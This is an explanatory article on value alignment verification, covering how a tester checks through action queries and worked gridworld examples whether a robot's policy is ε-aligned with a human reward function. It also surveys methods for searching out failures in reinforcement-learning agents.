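# Verifying whether a robot's policy matches a human reward function by querying actions at selected states

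## Robots, reward functions and tests by action query

Value alignment verification means finding out, with a small number of questions, whether a robot behaves as a human wants it to. "Robot" here covers any system that chooses actions, with or without a body. The task resembles a driving test. An examiner cannot watch a candidate on every road in every kind of weather, so she picks a few situations in which good and bad drivers act differently and bases her decision on those. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to build a similar "driver's test" that a human could give to any agent, with as few queries as possible.

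Brown, Schneider and Niekum (2020) presented a first version of *Value Alignment Verification* at a NeurIPS workshop. The full paper, with Anca Dragan as an additional author, appeared about half a year later in the proceedings of the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It treats both humans who can write down what they want and humans who cannot, and it contains proofs as well as experiments in gridworlds (small maps made of square cells) and in a simulated driving task. The workshop abstract does not mention the driving task. Panigrahi and Patnaik later spent about two months reproducing the full paper's claims for *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, and also tried the method on gridworlds with a wider choice of actions and a more complicated kind of reward. The ICML paper remains the usual reference for the problem, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) cites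 it for the formal treatment of checks on an agent's behaviour that need few queries.

In the simplest version of the problem, the tester knows the human's reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good the human considers it. The tester can put the robot in a situation, or describe one to it, and see what it does, but cannot read its program. A robot that can be tested only in this way has a *black-box policy*, and each test is an *action query*. The tester checks whether each action is among the best under the human's reward function, then uses the results to draw a conclusion about all the situations that were not tested.

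### Decisions in sequence

The definition of a right answer comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which one choice affects the next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's *state* is its battery charge, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, on a low charge, to drive home and recharge. The *transitions* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Searching on a high charge may leave the charge high or reduce it to low, and searching on a low charge may drain the battery. Each can earns a reward of 1, while a flat battery earns a reward of −3 because someone has to rescue the robot. The best action depends on more than the next reward,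 because searching on a high charge brings in more cans than waiting but may leave the robot with a low battery, which affects later rewards.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A tester therefore has to specify each state fully. If the right action when the battery is low also depends on whether someone is blocking the way to the charger, then "battery low" is not a complete state, and a question about it has no definite right answer.

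Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. They admit that this may look limiting but argue that it has proved flexible in practice. They also warn against rewarding the wrong thing. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, and not only for winning, might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. This is one way a robot can come to maximise something other than what its makers intended, and it means that a test involves up to two reward functions. The human's is the standard for the test, and the robot may have a different one or none.

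Since rewards arrive over many steps, the tester needs a rule for adding them up. The usual rule multiplies a reward by a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount keeps the total finite when the task never ends and favours rewards that come sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Brown and colleagues assume γ is below 1. If every run of the task ends, as in a board game or a trip through a maze, γ can be 1, which makes the total a plain sum.

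A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives a robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. With finitely many states and actions, one can write a policy as a lookup table. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes policies that depend only on the current state from more general ones that may depend on the whole history. When transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action and do not change over time, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so the tester can mark answers state by state without asking how the robot got there. A tester who also relies on the robot itself ignoring its history is making a separate assumption.

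Two functions turn all this into a marking scheme. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that a robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

The second function, Q, fixes the first action and lets the policy take over afterwards. Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′:

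$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An *optimal action* in $s$ is an action with $Q^{*}(s,a) = V^{*}(s)$. There may be several, and the tester must accept any of them. For every other action, the *action gap* $V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)$ is positive. It is the total reward that a robot loses by taking the action once and acting optimally afterwards.

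*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an optimal policy as one that has the highest value from all states at once. In a Markov decision process, a policy that takes an optimal action in every state meets this definition, so maximizing value from one state does not require accepting less from another. The tester can therefore set one standard for the whole environment, and either require the robot to meet it exactly from every state (exact alignment) or allow it to fall short by up to a fixed amount ε (ε-alignment).

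To find the optimal actions, the tester has to know the transitions as well as the reward function. He can then use *value iteration*, which starts from any guess at the values of the states and repeatedly replaces each one with the best total he could get from one action, using the current guesses for what follows. Murphy notes that each round reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. The work grows with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of separate facts that make up a state. Thirty yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. A test with few queries saves the robot's time, but the tester may still need a large computation to find the correct answers.

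One more piece of notation makes reward functions easier to compare. Brown and colleagues work with rewards that are weighted sums of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

The features $\phi_i$ describe the state, and the weights $w_i$ express how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. A car's features might be its speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. A weighted sum can represent many reward functions, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state, and in a finite environment every state can have its own feature. The total reward of a trip is also a weighted sum, so one can add up each feature along the way and apply the weights once at the end. Two reward functions over the same features differ only in a short list of weights.

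### Neighbouring problems

Brown and colleagues distinguish verification from three other problems that use the same tools. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A tester using action queries already has the human's reward function and need not infer the robot's; he only wants to know whether the robot's choices are good enough by the human's standard. *Policy evaluation* estimates how much total reward a policy collects. Its simplest form, which Murphy describes, requires running the policy many times and averaging the totals. An average over typical starting points can look fine even if the robot does something terrible in a state it rarely reaches. Verification covers every state, and each query concerns a single action rather than a whole run. *Machine teaching* is probably the closest of the three, since it also looks for a small,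 well-chosen set of examples. But a teacher picks examples to help a learner acquire the right behaviour, whereas a tester picks questions to reveal wrong behaviour, without expecting the robot to learn from them.

### The garden example

A small garden can illustrate most of what can happen in such a test. A robot carries tools through a network of path and flower-bed cells to a gate, where the trip ends. The human's reward function gives −1 for each path cell on the way, because of the time it takes, and −10 for each bed cell, because of the damage to the flowers. A trip therefore has two feature totals, the number of path cells and the number of bed cells, with weights of −1 and −10. Brown and colleagues use similar gridworlds, with a reward attached to each cell.

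The robot has a choice at only four junctions, J1 to J4. Everywhere else it can only move on to the next cell. No route from one junction passes through another, and the junctions and the gate carry no penalty, so the penalty for a choice is the total for the cells between the junction and the gate. At J1 the robot can go round the flower bed over three path cells or cut through it over one bed cell. J2 offers the same choice, but the way round is eight cells long. At J3 and J4 neither route crosses the bed. One route is shorter than the other at J3, and both are equally long at J4.

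| Junction | Choices and their costs | $V^{*}$ | Optimal actions | Action gap of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | round: 3; through the bed: 10 | −3 | round | 7 |
| J2 | round: 8; through the bed: 10 | −8 | round | 2 |
| J3 | left: 2; right: 4 (path only) | −2 | left | 2 |
| J4 | left: 3; right: 3 (path only) | −3 | left, right | none |

Because every route ends, the values need no discount and are plain sums, which can be found by counting cells instead of running value iteration. A discount would not change the human's optimal actions. It would shrink the penalty for distant cells, which would slightly increase the advantage of the long way round at J2 and leave the two equal paths at J4 equal. With two choices at each of four junctions, the garden allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different lookup tables. If a robot follows one of these tables, a tester can learn its whole policy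 by asking at all four junctions, but nobody can query every state in a real environment.

Four robots are up for testing:

- **Robot A** has a reward function of its own and always takes a route that is best under it. A path cell costs 1, as for the human, but a bed cell costs only 5.
- **Robot B** has no reward function. It follows a lookup table with one entry for each junction. The entry for J1 is "through the bed", and the other entries are optimal actions under the human's reward.
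- **Robot C** picks at random at J1. With probability 0.05 it goes through the bed there, and with probability 0.95 it goes round. At the other junctions it always takes an optimal action.
- **Robot D** works in the same way as robot A, but in its reward function a bed cell costs 8.

A and D add up costs without a discount, as the human does. If two routes cost the same under a robot's own reward function, the robot may take either. The tester knows none of this. He can only put each of the four robots at a junction and see which way it goes.

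Suppose the tester starts by putting robot A at J1. Under the human's reward function, going round has a $Q^{*}$ of −3 and going through the bed has a $Q^{*}$ of −10, so going round is the only optimal action. Robot A goes round, because under its own reward function the values are −3 for going round and −5 for going through the bed. The tester marks the answer as right. He sees only which way the robot turned, so he would give the same mark to a robot whose penalty for a bed cell was 10 or 1,000. If robot A had gone through the bed, he would have marked the answer as wrong, with a loss of 7. At J4 he would have to accept either action, so he would learn nothing about any of the four robots by querying them there.

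## What it means for a policy to match a reward function

Robot A takes the right route at J1, but at J2 it would take the wrong one. Whether it matches the human's reward function depends on how much its mistakes cost and how much loss the human will accept. *Value Alignment Verification* covers both with a single definition. A policy π is *ε-aligned* in an environment if

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

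Both values are totals under the human's reward function, whatever the robot is maximising. Their difference is the *loss* from s, the total reward that a robot gives up on average if it starts in s and follows π instead of an optimal policy. With ε = 0, the policy has to be optimal from every state, which is exact alignment. The tolerance ε has the same unit as the reward, so if the human doubled all the rewards, ε would have to double to keep the same standard. In the garden, ε = 1 allows a loss equal to one extra path cell per trip.

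At J2, robot A compares a cost of 8 for going round with its own cost of 5 for a bed cell, and cuts through. Under the human's reward function that trip is worth −10, and the best available trip is worth −8, so A loses 2. It loses nothing from the other junctions. Robot A is therefore misaligned for ε = 0 and for ε = 1, and aligned for ε = 3. The same calculation works for the other robots:

| Robot | Largest loss | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
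|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, from J2 | misaligned | misaligned | aligned |
| B | 7, from J1 | misaligned | misaligned | misaligned |
| C | 0.35, from J1 | misaligned | aligned | aligned |
| D | between 0 and 2, from J2 | aligned only if it always goes round | aligned if it cuts through at most half the time | aligned |

Robot C does well because values are expected totals. Cutting through the bed at J1 earns 7 less reward than going round, but C does it on one trip in twenty, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. A rare large loss counts the same as a frequent small one if their averages are equal. A human who cannot accept even an occasional trampled flower bed has to choose ε = 0 or attach a larger penalty to bed cells. With a penalty of 100, C would lose 0.05 × 97 = 4.85 and would be misaligned for ε = 3 too.

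At J2, both routes have a penalty of 8 under Robot D's reward function, so D may take either. Because alignment is a property of the policy, two robots with this reward function can get different results if they break the tie differently.

The definition compares the robot with the best any policy could do. Every trip from J2 incurs a penalty of at least 8, so that much doesn't count against the robot. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, use the same measure to test learned policies in AI planning. They argue that a failure no policy could have avoided is not the tested policy's fault, and that earlier testing methods ignored this. They call a state a "bug" if the policy's value there is worse than the optimum. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give the example of a car. If an object crashes into it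 and no policy could have prevented the crash, there is no bug, but there is one if the car accelerates towards a wall.

### Ties, reward functions and averages

A tester who checks the robot against a single optimal policy may fail a robot that is also optimal, though this check would be simpler. Left and right are equally good at J4, so if the chosen policy goes left there, the tester will fail a robot just for going right. Two of the garden's 16 lookup tables are optimal, and so is any policy that follows them at J1 to J3 and chooses randomly between left and right at J4, whatever the probabilities.

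Counting disagreements also ignores how much value each one loses. Robots A and B each depart from the optimal actions at one of four junctions, but A loses 2 and B loses 7. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in judging how well a learned policy reproduces an expert's behaviour. They consider comparing policies inadequate because a difference in one state may decide whether the task succeeds. They recommend comparing values instead, since two different optimal policies have the same value. Their measure combines the losses from all states into one number, which can be done in several ways. Taking only the largest loss gives the quantity that ε limits.

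The definition of ε-alignment refers only to the robot's policy, so it applies to all four robots, including Robot B, which has no reward function. Comparing a robot's reward function with the human's would be an unreliable test, because different reward functions can have the same optimal policies and similar ones can lead to different behaviour. For example, Robot D's penalty for a bed cell is only 2 lower than the human's, and that is enough to make the robot indifferent at J2.

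Achieving the highest average total reward from the usual starting states is a weaker requirement than exact alignment. Most people would probably measure this average first, and *Value Alignment Verification* uses it in its notation to define an optimal policy. Suppose that 99 trips in 100 start at J1 and one starts at J2. Robot A then loses 2 on one trip in 100, an average of 0.02 per trip. If no trip starts at J2, its average loss is zero and it counts as optimal, even though its largest loss over all states is still 2.

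Kakade and Langford encountered this problem in their study of how robots learn, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They write that the average return from the usual starting states is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even though the robot may need such improvements to do nearly as well as possible. They propose restarting the learner in a wider range of states and giving those states more weight. ε-alignment is stricter because a good result in one state cannot make up for a bad one in another.

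### States the robot never reaches

The requirement covers every state, including those the robot never reaches. If all trips start at J1, J3 or J4, robot A never reaches J2, so it never cuts through a flower bed. It is still misaligned for ε = 1, which looks harsh because A fails for a mistake it will not make.

One reason to accept the harshness is that the robot may later start from a different state, such as J2. The tester also does not know which states the robot avoids, because that depends on the policy he is checking, and he may want to use the same test on other robots that avoid different states.

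Discounting is another reason to apply the requirement beyond starting states. If it applied only there, a robot could make serious mistakes late in a trip and still meet it. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 2 that occurs 100 steps into the trip counts as only 0.73 at the start, which is within a tolerance of 1. In the state where the robot makes the mistake, the loss is the full 2, which exceeds the tolerance.

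Watching the robot on ordinary trips is a poor way to check what it does in states it rarely reaches. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two actions lead left and one leads right, towards the goal. With a chain length of 50, a robot that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to get from the left end to the goal, so an observer would practically never see what it does near the goal. A tester could query the robot's action at a state there directly, using only one query.

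The standard is hard to apply everywhere, and Brown and colleagues, who proposed it, did not do so in a pilot study for *Value Alignment Verification*. To check their test, they needed to know which reward functions were really aligned. They generated one optimal trajectory for each reward function and labelled the function as aligned if the trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it leaves out states that are hard to reach with a reasonable policy, but they think it is good enough for a pilot.

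The objection is stronger for states that no policy can reach from any possible start. A list of states made by combining separate facts will often contain some, such as one where a robot has delivered its tools but is still carrying them. The tester can drop these, since no behaviour in them can harm the human. He should not drop a state merely because a well-behaved robot would avoid it, since a misaligned robot may go there.

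### How small losses add up

An action query shows what the robot does in one state, but the loss from that state depends on everything the robot does afterwards. A robot can therefore choose the right action in the queried state and still have a large loss. In the driving example of Jain and colleagues, a car that accelerates towards a wall may have turned a corner 27 steps earlier. All the states in between count as bugs, even if the car did nothing wrong in them. The tester needs a formula that relates the loss from a state to the individual actions that cause it.

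Kakade and Langford proved such a formula, now known as the *performance difference lemma*. Write L(s) for the loss V\*(s) − V^π(s), and g(s, a) for the action gap V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). In state s the robot takes action a with probability π(a | s). Adding and subtracting Q\*(s, a) splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\big(V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)\big) + \big(Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

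The part in the left-hand pair of round brackets is the action gap. The other part compares two robots that both take action a now. They collect the same reward R(s) and arrive in each next state s′ with the same probability. From then on, one acts optimally and the other follows π, so they differ by the loss from s′, discounted by one step:

$$L(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]$$

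The loss from a state is thus the expected action gap in that state plus the discounted expected loss from the next one. The same equation holds for the next state, and for the one after it. Substituting again and again gives

$$L(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, g(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0,\ \pi\right].$$

After n substitutions, the remainder is γⁿ times the expected loss from the state at step n. Losses in a finite environment have an upper limit, so the remainder shrinks to zero as n grows if γ is below 1. If every trip ends after a limited number of steps, as in the garden, no loss remains after the last step, so the formula also holds without a discount. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, writes out the same steps and leaves the version for trips of fixed length as an exercise.

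The general lemma compares any two policies, and the version here uses an optimal policy as the reference. Kakade and Langford also multiply all values by 1 − γ and use the *advantage* of an action, which is Q minus V. For an optimal policy, the advantage is the negative of the action gap.

A tester can calculate the action gaps before seeing the robot, because they depend only on the environment and the human's reward function. But how often each gap enters the sum depends on the robot, because the expectation is taken over the states and actions that its policy produces. For robot A starting at J2, the sum contains one gap of 2. For robot C starting at J1, it contains a gap of 7 with probability 0.05, which again gives 0.35.

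Suppose a path outside the garden has ten junctions in a row, and a robot takes an action with a gap of 0.5 at each one. Without a discount, it loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 in total. Each action gap is the reward lost by making one mistake and then behaving optimally, but this robot makes a mistake at every junction. With ε = 1, each action gap is within the tolerance, but the policy loses five times as much as the human allows. A discount of 0.99 reduces the total only slightly, to 4.78. If the path never ended and the robot lost 0.5 at every step, its loss with that discount would be 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

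This robot's misalignment would be hard to trace to a single action. Jain and colleagues look for a *fault*, meaning a decision that may take the robot from a state where some policy can still guarantee safety to a state where none can. That works when a sharp line separates safe states from unsafe ones. But on the path with ten junctions, correcting any one action still leaves a loss of 4.5, and reducing the loss to 1 would require correcting eight.

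A stricter limit on each action can keep the total loss within the tolerance. If a trip involves at most ten choices and each has a gap of at most 0.1, the total loss cannot exceed 1. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, the corresponding limit is 0.01. But either limit would also reject a robot that loses 0.5 once and then makes no more mistakes, although its loss is well within the tolerance. For ε above zero, no limit on single actions separates aligned from misaligned policies in general, so the tester has to consider how the gaps add up along the robot's route.

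This difficulty disappears when ε = 0. Action gaps are never negative, so their sum is zero only if every gap the robot can incur is zero. A policy is therefore exactly aligned if and only if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability is optimal.

The rule relies on a discount below 1 or on every trip ending. Steinmetz and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a robot only has to reach a goal, however long it takes. From each of two neighbouring states, it can move either to the goal or to the other state. Moving to the other state is optimal, since the robot can still reach the goal from there. A robot that always does so takes an optimal action in both states but goes back and forth forever, a kind of loop the garden doesn't have. With a reward for reaching the goal and a discount below 1, each detour would delay the reward and so have a positive action gap.

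### The test as an optimisation problem

With alignment defined, *Value Alignment Verification* states the tester's task as a search for the smallest test that keeps two kinds of error rare. A *false positive* is a misaligned robot that passes, and a *false negative* is an aligned robot that fails. Let 𝒯 be the set of queries the tester could ask, Π the set of policies the robot might have, and T the test he chooses:

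$$
\begin{aligned}
&\min_{T \subseteq \mathcal{T}} |T| \quad \text{such that for every policy } \pi \in \Pi:\\
&\pi \text{ is not } \varepsilon\text{-aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\pi \text{ passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{fpr}}\\
&\pi \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\pi \text{ fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{fnr}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula printed in the paper applies the two conditions to each state separately, which cannot be quite what Brown and colleagues meant. Under that formula, Robot B would count as misaligned because it loses 7 from J1, and also as aligned because it loses nothing from J3. The version above follows their definition of alignment, under which a single bad state makes a robot misaligned.

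Both bounds are necessary because a useless test can satisfy either one alone. A test with no questions never fails an aligned robot, since it passes every robot, and a test that fails every robot has no false positives. The bounds are on probabilities because a robot may choose its actions at random. For example, if the tester queries robot C once at J1, the robot goes round, and so passes, with probability 0.95.

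The bounds hold for every policy in Π, however unusual. The tester cannot calculate from them alone what share of the robots that pass are aligned, because that also depends on how many of the tested robots are misaligned. Suppose 900 of 1,000 robots are misaligned and both error rates are 5 percent. Then 45 misaligned robots and 95 aligned ones pass, so about a third of those that pass are misaligned.

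The size of the smallest test depends heavily on Π and ε. Suppose the tester knows that the robot follows one of the garden's 16 lookup tables. For exact alignment, he can avoid errors of both kinds with three queries, at J1, J2 and J3. He needs all three because, for each of these junctions, some table is wrong only there. With ε = 1 he still needs all three, since the smallest gap is 2. With ε = 3 a single query at J1 is enough, because a mistake at J2 or J3 lowers the reward by only 2, and these losses cannot add up when no trip passes through more than one junction.

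In an appendix, *Value Alignment Verification* sketches a general method for action queries, in which the tester fails any robot that takes an action with a gap larger than ε. Brown and colleagues claim that this never fails an ε-aligned robot. That is true of robots that follow a lookup table, because their loss from a state is at least as large as the gap of the action they take there. It is not true of all robots that choose at random. Robot C is aligned for ε = 1, but on one trip in twenty from J1 it takes an action with a gap of 7. The method can also pass a robot that is not ε-aligned. The robot that loses 0.5 at each of ten junctions would pass with ε = 1 however many times the tester queried it. The paper's practical tests for action queries are for exact alignment, where neither problem arises.

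## What a wrong answer establishes, and how wrong answers are searched for

For exact alignment, one wrong answer is enough. Suppose the tester puts robot A at J2 and watches it cut through the flower bed. The action has a gap of 2, and the robot must take it with some probability above zero, since it has just done so. Every term in the formula for the loss is zero or positive, so the loss from a state is at least the gap of any one action times the probability that the robot takes it:

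$$L(s) \ge \pi(a \mid s)\, g(s,a) > 0$$

Exact alignment requires a loss of zero from every state, so robot A fails and the tester can stop. He doesn't need to know what kind of robot he is testing, because the inequality also holds for robot B, which has no reward function, and for robot C, which picks at random. The three practical tests for action queries in *Value Alignment Verification* rely on this. They may pass a misaligned robot, but Brown and colleagues designed them never to fail an aligned one.

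### What the tester takes for granted

The inference assumes that the human's reward function is stated correctly, but it assumes nothing about the robot's character. If the human minds a damaged bed cell only half as much as the stated reward implies, the route through the bed at J2 has a cost of 5, and robot A chose well. A wrong answer therefore shows that the robot's action conflicts with the stated reward function, and the error may be in the statement.

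The tester must also compute the optimal actions correctly. If he counts eleven path cells at J2 where there are eight, he will expect robots to cut through the bed and will fail every robot that goes round. In larger environments he will probably use value iteration, which he has to stop after a finite number of rounds. If each of his Q\* values may be off by up to η, the difference between two of them may be off by up to 2η, so a computed gap proves a mistake only if it is larger than 2η. With η = 1.5, the gap of 7 at J1 is large enough but the gap of 2 at J2 is not. Even a rounding error could make left look better than right at J4, so he also needs a small tolerance when testing for exact alignment.

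A third assumption is that the robot perceived the state the tester intended. Suppose the robot mistakes J2 for another junction. If it would make the same mistake on an ordinary trip, the mistake is part of its policy and the wrong answer still counts. But if the test caused the mistake, perhaps because a written description left out the length of the path, the robot has answered a different question. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for testing learned policies, gives the example of a spaceship that receives a false altitude reading, fires its thrusters too late and crashes. The crash shows that the controller is vulnerable to a bad sensor, but not that it acts badly when the reading is correct.

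Finally, the answer has to be the action the robot's policy actually takes. A robot may describe one action and take another, so watching it is safer than asking it. Even an observed action may come from an earlier version of the policy. Developers often keep logs of the runs in which an agent learned its task, and earlier studies had treated failures in these logs as failures of the finished agent. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the logged runs with the finished agents. In a simulated parking task, 91 of 4,547 results changed, and 71 of those went from fail to pass, more than half of the failures in the log. In a simulated driving task, 518 of 5,162 results changed, most from pass to fail. Later training probably explains many of the changes, although chance events in a simulator can also change a result. Either way, testers should query the version of the robot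 they want to judge.

A tester who doubts the stated reward function can still catch some mistakes by comparing a robot's answers with each other. This is an example of *metamorphic testing*, which Gimitest supports. Suppose the way round at J2 grows from eight cells to twelve. A robot that cut through the bed before should still do so, because the alternative has become worse. If it now goes round, its two answers cannot both be optimal, whatever the penalty for a bed cell, as long as path cells have some penalty. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, so a robot can pass this test and still be wrong.

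### The cause and the size of a mistake

A wrong answer does not prove that the robot has the wrong reward function. Robot A's reward function is wrong because it gives too little weight to flowers, but a robot with exactly the human's reward function could behave in the same way. Its map may be out of date and show the way round at J2 as eleven cells long, so that cutting through the bed appears to earn more reward. Or its map may be correct but its planner may search only routes of up to seven cells. Such a planner finds both routes at J1 and picks the way round, but at J2 it finds only the route through the bed.

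Both of these robots go round at J1, cut through at J2 and take an optimal action at J3 and J4, just like robot A. No action query in the current garden can distinguish the three. They are equally misaligned, because alignment depends only on the policy, but they need different repairs: a new reward function, a new map or a better planner. Changing the garden could help identify which repair is needed. If the way round at J2 were six cells long, robot A would still cut through, while the robot with the limited planner would find and take the way round.

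To attribute a wrong answer to the robot's reward function, the tester has to assume that the robot knows how the environment works and is rational, meaning that each of its actions is optimal under its own reward function. Under these assumptions, going through the bed at J2 shows that one bed cell is no worse than eight path cells under the robot's reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* assumes rationality for its provable tests and leaves weaker assumptions to future work.

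A wrong answer is also little help in estimating the size of the loss. The gap is a lower limit only if the robot follows a lookup table. If the robot picks at random, the limit is the gap times an unknown probability, which may be close to zero. A robot that cuts through the bed at J1 once in a thousand trips loses only 0.007 on average, but it may do so when the tester is watching. The gap is not an upper limit either, because the robot may make more mistakes later in the same trip, as on the path with ten junctions, or do much worse from a state that the tester did not query. He can report the gap alongside a wrong answer, but he should not present it as the robot's loss.

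### When small losses are acceptable

If the human accepts losses up to ε, a suboptimal action no longer proves that the robot is misaligned. The rule in the appendix of *Value Alignment Verification* fails a robot only for an action with a gap above ε. This rule never fails an aligned robot that follows a lookup table, but it can fail an aligned robot that picks actions at random, such as robot C.

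An aligned robot can take such an action with probability at most ε/g, where g is the action's gap, because taking it with probability p causes a loss of at least p × g. At J1, with ε = 1, an aligned robot can cut through the bed on up to one trip in seven. The chance that the tester wrongly fails robot C rises with the number of queries at J1, from 5 percent with one query to 40 percent with ten and more than 99 percent with a hundred.

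This affects rational robots too, since they can choose at random between actions they consider equally good. Robot D is indifferent between the two routes at J2. If it cuts through the bed there on 40 percent of trips, its loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it is aligned for ε = 1. But it fails under the rule in the appendix as soon as the tester sees it take that route, because the gap is 2.

A tester can avoid most false alarms by querying J1 a hundred times and failing the robot only if it cuts through the bed at least fifteen times, just over one in seven. Robot C would do so about five times on average, and it would reach fifteen in fewer than one test in a thousand. These figures assume that the robot makes a fresh choice each time. A robot whose true rate is close to one in seven could still pass or fail, and the count doesn't measure mistakes at other junctions. A robot that follows a lookup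 table gives the same answer every time, so 99 of the queries are wasted on it.

Some humans may still prefer the rule in the appendix. If a single trip through the flower bed is unacceptable, they are right to fail robot C. But their standard then limits every action the robot might take, rather than its average loss.

### Searching for failures in one robot

One wrong answer can prove more than many right ones, so a tester may prefer to use all his queries to look for a mistake in a particular robot rather than run a fixed test meant for any robot. Researchers in software testing have developed several ways to do this for learned policies, but by a failure they usually mean something other than a wrong answer to a query. Their test case is a starting situation. The agent acts from there until the run ends, and it fails if it crashes, falls or loses. All four garden robots would pass such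 a test, since they always reach the gate.

The simplest approach is to test starting situations at random, but this takes a long time if the agent rarely fails. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Their method, Prior Random Testing, relies on the tester's idea of where the task is hardest. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The hardest starts are at the edges of the permitted range, where the cart is far from the centre and already moving, and the pole is tilted.

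The method picks the first starting state at random. For each later one, it finds the variable with the widest range of values that earlier tests have not tried, and picks a new value from that range. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that variable and repeats this for the next variable, until every variable has a value. An untried range at the edge counts double one in the middle, so the method tries the edges early but eventually spreads its tests over the whole range. If the tester expects the hardest starting states to be in the middle, they can use a formula that swaps the edges and the middle.

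Lin and colleagues compared their method with random testing and several others, including MDPFuzz, which makes small changes to earlier starts and favours those with low rewards. They repeated each experiment 20 times and counted the tests needed to find the first failure:

| Task | What counts as a failure | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | the pole tips over or the cart goes too far | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
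| Lunar Lander | the lander crashes | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | the car doesn't reach the flag within 200 steps | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | the walking robot falls | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so MDPFuzz can't use rewards to tell which starts are close to a failure. In Mountain Car, the failures lie in an area surrounded by low rewards, and MDPFuzz finds them quickly. Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, did less well there because the failures were some distance from where they had expected them. On Humanoid, they left out one component of MDPFuzz because it would have taken too long to run, and the advantage of Prior Random Testing over two other rival methods was not statistically significant. Prior Random Testing seems to work well when the tester has a good idea of what makes a task difficult.

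DREAMTEST uses the agent's training log instead of the tester's intuition. Its central part is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in a task. Xu and colleagues train it on the log to predict the agent's next action, its next observation, whether the run will end and whether it will end in failure. Given a new start c, they use the model to generate K imaginary runs without the simulator, and calculate a score:

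$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} p_{k,t}\, f_{k,t}$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that run k ends at step t, and $f_{k,t}$ is the model's failure prediction for that step. A search algorithm looks for starts with high scores, and the tester runs the best candidates in the real simulator. Errors in the world model can waste tests, but they can't produce a false failure, because a failure counts only if it occurs in the simulator.

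Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 runs in the simulator and counted only failures from starting points that had not already failed in the log. Their best version, which averages ten world models, found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking task, 21.5 in the task of keeping a humanoid upright and 12.2 in the driving task. The best of the other methods that used a learned predictor found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on average in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid.

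These numbers measure how well a search finds failures, not how often the agent fails. The best search made the humanoid fall in 43 percent of its runs, but the finished agent fell after only about 7 percent of the starts that Xu and colleagues took from the log. Many failures may also share a cause. With one search algorithm, about 37 of the 50 driving tests failed, but 33 of them exactly repeated starts from the log that had already failed. This hardly matters for deciding whether a robot is aligned, since one genuine failure is enough to show that it isn't, but it matters more to a developer who wants to find and fix different faults.

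### From a lost run to a wrong action

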